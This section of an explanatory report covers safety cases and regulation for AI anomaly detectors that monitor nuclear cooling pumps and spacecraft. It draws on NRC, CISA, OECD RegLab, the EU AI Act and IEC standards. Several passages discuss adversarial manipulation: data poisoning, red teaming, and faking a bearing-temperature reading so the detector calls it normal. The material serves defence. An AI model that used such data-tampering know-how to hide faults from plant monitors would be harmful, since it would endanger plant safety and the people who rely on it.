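### When the monitor replaces a test or acts automatically

The same monitor needs a different case if its permitted use changes.

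| | Gives advice | Replaces quarterly tests | Stops the pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main claim | The pump is no less available than before | Faults stay hidden no longer than they did with the tests | Automatic stops prevent more harm than they cause |
| Most important evidence | The other safeguards continue | The detection rate for every fault that the test would reveal | The rate of unwanted stops and the plant's ability to withstand one |
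| Is 9 faults out of 12 enough? | Yes | No | No, because it gives no rate of unwanted stops |
| What could defeat the claim | Staff neglect their other checks | The sensors cannot reveal one kind of fault | Someone triggers a false alarm on purpose |

If the plant keeps one test every two years, the detector has to find 87.5% of faults to match quarterly testing, as calculated earlier. Its recorded result of 75% falls short even before allowing for the small sample. The plant could still use the monitor as advice, and the safety case should be explicit about that limit so that nobody later cites the advisory approval as a reason to drop a test. Operators who want to replace tests with monitoring can consult the use case that Idaho National Laboratory (2025) prepared for the NRC on meeting inservice-testing requirements with condition monitoring.

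When a detector triggers action automatically, the safety case needs an estimate of how often it will fail, which is hard to produce. The US, UK and Canadian nuclear regulators said in a joint paper on AI in September 2024 that "no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component" (quoted by Weslan Hansen in MeriTalk).

An acceptance test measures detection and false-positive rates on past recordings. Those rates apply to next year only if next year's faults, sensors and operating conditions are similar, and the test cannot show how likely that is. This likelihood is even harder to estimate when someone might attack the system, because it then depends on what the attacker decides to do.

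The safety case can avoid relying on an estimate of how often the detector will be wrong if a fixed rule with its own sensor has to agree before the pump stops. The rule's failure rate then limits the rate of unwanted stops. For missed faults, the case still has to rely on the protection system.

### The joint guidance of December 2025

CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, the source of the earlier warning about drift, is the joint work of nine agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The document concentrates on machine learning and language models, but operators can also apply it to older statistical methods such as PCA. It has four principles:

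1. Understand AI, including its particular risks, its secure development and the training that staff need.
2. Consider whether AI suits the task, what data it needs and what role suppliers play.
3. Establish governance and testing, with clear responsibilities.
4. Build in oversight and ways to fail safely.

Under the second principle, an operator should consider whether an established method already meets the need. The acceptance test's comparison with simpler methods provides the evidence.

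For oversight, the agencies want operators to keep an inventory of AI components and everything that relies on them. Operators should record inputs and outputs, and log the AI system's actions under its own identity. They should know the conditions in which the system gives wrong results and its ratio of false alarms to real events. Staff should be able to check a result against another sensor or their own senses. The agencies advise operators to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, because a problem can grow before anyone notices it.

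For fail-safe design, the operator should set thresholds below which the plant stops using the AI system and returns to conventional automation or manual work. The operator should also add the new ways the AI system can fail, and instructions for bypassing or replacing it, to the plant's existing safety and incident procedures.

The demands on suppliers are the most specific part, and an operator can put them directly into a contract. A supplier should:

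- describe every AI feature in the product;
- list the software components and state where it hosts the model;
- tell customers if it learns that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action;
- accept limits on using the plant's data for training;
- say whether the product can run on site without a constant internet connection;
- let the operator switch AI features on and off.

The guidance is less helpful on how good a detector must be. Its fictional example is a system that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. The success measures are 25% less downtime, 15% lower maintenance costs and a 10% improvement in overall equipment effectiveness. False alarms should be "rare", but the example gives no number for them and no acceptable rate of missed failures. The only risk it lists is that staff might replace equipment too early. A safety case modelled on this example would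 leave out missed failures, the error that matters most for a safety-related pump.

The agencies also recommend continuously updating models with new plant data, which raises the retraining dilemma. They advise validating models in a simulated environment before deployment, but this helps only if the validation includes slow faults.

To address adversarial manipulation, the guidance recommends AI red teaming, in which testers look for weaknesses as an attacker would. It also recommends that operators include adversarial inputs and contaminated data in their threat models. The guidance is voluntary and doesn't specify a test method or a pass mark.

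### Nuclear plants

The US rules that matter most for pump monitoring predate the current interest in AI. NRC regulations make the ASME pump tests binding, whatever kind of model a plant uses. Another regulation, 10 CFR 73.54, requires nuclear plants to protect digital systems tied to safety functions from cyberattack, but it is a general security rule and contains no test for learned models.

The joint paper by the three regulators is not binding. According to Hansen, they recommend continuous monitoring, reliable data, clear documentation and a modular design that makes problems easier to isolate. ONR reproduces the paper's diagram, which sorts uses of AI by their autonomy and by the consequences of a failure. An advisory monitor for a minor pump ranks low on both. If the monitor replaces a test, its failure would have more serious consequences, but its autonomy would stay the same.

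#### The gap review

In 2023 the NRC began to review whether its rules could accommodate AI. According to the NRC's account of the resulting report, published in October 2024, the review covered more than 500 regulatory guides and the framework is "generally sufficient". The Southwest Research Institute, which carried out the review, found potential gaps in 71 guides.

Nuclear Engineering International explains the eight categories of gap. The largest covers periodic testing, monitoring and reporting, where the guides are written for work done by people. The others cover manual actions in general, special computations, testing before operation, control-room conditions under autonomous operation, safety-related software, radiation safety, and staff training. Most of the regulations require an action without saying that a person must perform it, so they leave more room for AI than the guides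 do.

*AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group* (Dennis, 2025) summarises the institute's six recommendations. The NRC should write guidance on data quality, on testing for rare events, on fail-safe design in safety systems, and on testing and documenting calculations and predictions. It should also study the work of other federal agencies and run a pilot programme with technology the industry is likely to use.

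An NRC working group then considered nine ways to respond. It favoured several kinds of guidance, such as technical reports, interim guidance and a general guide on AI, starting with particular uses such as online monitoring. Its least preferred options were revising the guides one by one, relying on consensus AI standards, making no change, and writing new regulations.

Even when a framework is "generally sufficient", an applicant may still not know what to submit. Dennis acknowledges that without guidance, applicants and reviewers struggle to judge whether a submission is complete. He reports that early meetings and shared drafts have helped. A plant that wants to replace a pump test should therefore show the NRC its list of claims before it spends a year collecting evidence.

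#### A practice review of condition monitoring

*What Would Review of an AI Application Look Like?* (Vilim, Munson and Dennis, 2025) describes a tabletop exercise that comes closest to a real review of a monitor. Argonne National Laboratory prepared a mock submission and Sandia National Laboratories developed the evaluation, with NRC staff taking part.

The submission concerned a system that purifies liquid sodium at an Argonne test facility. Its software compares measurements with a physics-based model that engineers had calibrated on recorded data, then uses the differences to rank the likely faults in components and sensors. The software is strictly a diagnostic tool rather than an anomaly detector, but the reviewers' questions apply to both.

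Sandia's team first rated how ready the submission was for review in each of five areas, from 1 (not addressed) to 4 (comprehensive), and then evaluated its safety in the same areas. The last column below applies this readiness scale to the invented pump case.

| Area | What the reviewer wants to know | The pump case |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | How well does the model do its task? | 3: tested on this pump's own faults |
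| Bias and robustness | Will it behave unexpectedly in service? | 2: some tests, but weak at low flow |
| Transparency | Can people understand whether it is right? | 3: the engineer sees the expected value and the reading |
| Safety and security | Could someone subvert it? | 2: the team knows the weak points but has not measured them |
| Usability | Could it lead people to unsafe decisions? | 2: a basic display and a log of checks |

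To move from 2 to 3 for security, the team would have to quantify the monitor's vulnerability. Calculating the largest deviation that raises no alarm would be a good start.

The reviewers also asked how the developers had divided the data for training and testing, how accuracy varied with each input, and what would happen if staff removed a faulty sensor. They asked how the plant would set the detection threshold, decide when to recalibrate, and combine the results with its maintenance procedures. In the published questions, they did not ask for tests on deliberately altered data, although data poisoning and model tampering appear as examples under security.

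Vilim and colleagues point out that the most accurate model may not make the safest system, and propose deriving the required accuracy from its effect on safety. The pump calculation is a small example of this approach, and it showed that changing the response to an alarm could protect the pump's availability better than a more accurate model would.

The exercise has not yet produced official acceptance criteria. The programme in NRC's *Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Applications Workshops* lists a presentation on the draft report in March 2026, and a non-exhaustive search found no final version. According to NRC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), the agency is adopting the term "super intelligence" for the same technologies under an executive order of September 2026, so searching for that term may also turn up these documents.

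#### The international mock case

The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency ran a similar exercise with regulators, plant operators and technology developers from several countries. Its RegLab project examined an AI application that detects anomalies in a plant's operating data in real time. Participants wrote a mock case covering safety, security, environmental protection and safeguards (the controls that keep nuclear material from being diverted to weapons). They then discussed it at two workshops.

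According to OECD NEA's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations*, participants wanted an AI system to provide measurable, auditable reasons for its results. They also concluded that explanations alone are insufficient where a failure could seriously affect safety, so independent layers of protection remain necessary. A clear explanation can still mislead if the data are false. If someone has changed a bearing temperature reading from 38 °C to 31 °C, the detector can correctly explain that 31 °C is close to the expected value, even though the bearing is at 38 °C.

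Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) reports that participants suggested safeguards for more ambitious uses of AI, such as justifying running a plant closer to its operating limits. They proposed confirming the AI's output with a fixed rule or a physics model, checking the data independently, and setting tight boundaries that prevent the system from working outside the conditions it was trained on. They also warned that giving regulators live plant data might shift legal responsibility away from the operator.

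All of this concerned a hypothetical plant, so it does not show that a regulator would accept a real monitor. Participants recommended working groups on verification, training and the practical limits of AI. OECD NEA (2025) lists AI and cyber security among the planned RegLab topics for 2026 and 2027.

ONR was more encouraging about its own two trial cases, finding no fundamental reason why they would conflict with the UK's existing framework, which sets safety goals and lets operators decide how to meet them. It added that a plant may need extra protective measures during commissioning and early operation, until people better understand the AI system's risks. For a pump monitor meant to replace a test, the obvious measure is to keep the test for the first few years.

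### Spacecraft

A satellite's safety case usually goes to the organisation that owns or pays for the mission, and its requirements come mainly from the contract. In Europe, space agencies and industry write common standards through the European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS). Its machine-learning handbook, ECSS-E-HB-40-02A (November 2024), gives guidance on developing and verifying learned functions for space systems but, like all ECSS handbooks, contains no binding requirements. The ECSS standards on software engineering and product assurance bind a supplier when the customer includes them in the contract.

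NASA projects have to follow the agency's software requirements, NPR 7150.2, and its software assurance standard, NASA-STD-8739.8. Under the assurance standard, software can count as safety-critical if it detects or reports a potentially hazardous state, even if it takes no action, so a team can't assume that an advisory display is exempt. If the display is the only way to learn that a battery is overheating, the project has to examine it much more closely than a tool that helps engineers review old telemetry.

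The European Commission proposed an EU Space Act in June 2025, with rules on safety, resilience and environmental sustainability that would apply from 2030. The rules are not binding until the European Parliament and the member states adopt them, so teams planning missions for the 2030s should check the legislation's current status and final wording before citing it.

The safety case for a satellite also has to name a separate measurement that can confirm an alarm, because a technician can't check the satellite with a hand-held meter as in the pump case. If the detector runs on board, the case should also cover the response to a false alarm while the satellite is out of contact. A mission owner who wants tests with altered telemetry should specify the kinds and sizes of alteration in the contract.

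### The EU AI Act

The AI Act places binding duties on "high-risk" systems, including AI systems intended as safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A safety component is a part that performs a safety function, or whose failure endangers people's health and safety or property. The Act's introductory text describes safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that directly protect the infrastructure or the people around it, such as systems that monitor water pressure. It excludes components meant solely for cybersecurity.

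A detector that suggests when to overhaul a feedwater pump is probably outside this category if a missed fault would lead only to an unplanned repair. The category probably does include a detector that replaces the test of an emergency cooling pump, because a missed fault could endanger people. Cases between these are hard to classify, since "property" in the definition might include the pump itself. The plant should record its reasoning and review it whenever the detector's permitted use changes.

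The dates have also changed. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by The National Law Review in July 2026, reports that the high-risk duties now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as electricity supply, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under certain EU safety laws.

For high-risk systems, the Act requires risk management, testing against predefined metrics, records, human oversight and a suitable level of robustness. Where appropriate, it also requires protection against contaminated training data and inputs designed to mislead the model. The Act explicitly requires adversarial testing only for the most capable general-purpose models, so the supplier of a pump monitor must decide how to show that its protections work.

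### Functional-safety standards

Functional safety concerns equipment that must act correctly to prevent harm, such as a shutdown system. The main general standard, IEC 61508, sets four safety integrity levels, and higher levels require greater reliability. Its 2010 edition advises against using AI for fault correction at level 2 and above. A monitor performs a safety function of this kind if it stops a pump to prevent an accident, but not if it is only advisory.

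ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024, discusses how to use AI in and around safety functions. It is a technical report, so it contains no requirements for a product to meet. A specification with requirements, ISO/IEC TS 22440, was still in preparation in 2025, so a buyer should check its status before accepting a supplier's claim of compliance.

CISA and its partners consider current AI standards better suited to office computing than to operational technology, and warn that AI systems may not meet the strict safety standards that apply there. This is another reason to keep AI out of the certified shutdown function.

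### Binding rules and adversarial testing

The table separates what an operator must follow from what it may choose to follow. The last column shows how fully each text addresses deliberately altered data.

| Text | Status | Treatment of altered data |
|---|---|---|
| NRC rules on pump tests | Binding on US plants | Physical tests of the pump, with no test of a model |
| UK duty to reduce risks | Binding | No fixed test, so the operator has to justify its own |
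| EU AI Act, for high-risk monitors | Binding, with duties from December 2027 | Protective measures where appropriate, no specific test |
| IEC 61508 | Binding where a law or contract requires it | No adversarial test for learned models |
| Joint guidance of December 2025 | Voluntary | Red teaming and threat models, no pass mark |
| US, UK and Canadian principles | Voluntary | General advice to counter system vulnerabilities |
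| Tabletop exercise | Research | Asks whether someone could subvert the system, but the published questions include no test |
| RegLab | Research | No such test among the main published findings |

None of these texts specifies which readings a tester should alter, by how much, or what result is good enough. Regulators know that guidance on AI and security is incomplete. According to Washington Technology's *NRC seeks research foundation for AI regulation in nuclear plants* (2026), the NRC sought a contractor in May 2026 to map the cybersecurity risks of AI in nuclear plants and find gaps in the existing guidance.

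Until such guidance exists, the operator has to set its own requirement and defend it. For the cooling-water pump, the case also needs a sub-claim that someone who alters the database cannot hide a dangerous fault for more than three months. The monitor cannot support this claim because it reads the same database, but the quarterly test can if the technician reads the instruments at the pump and compares the readings with reference values that nobody can change through the database.
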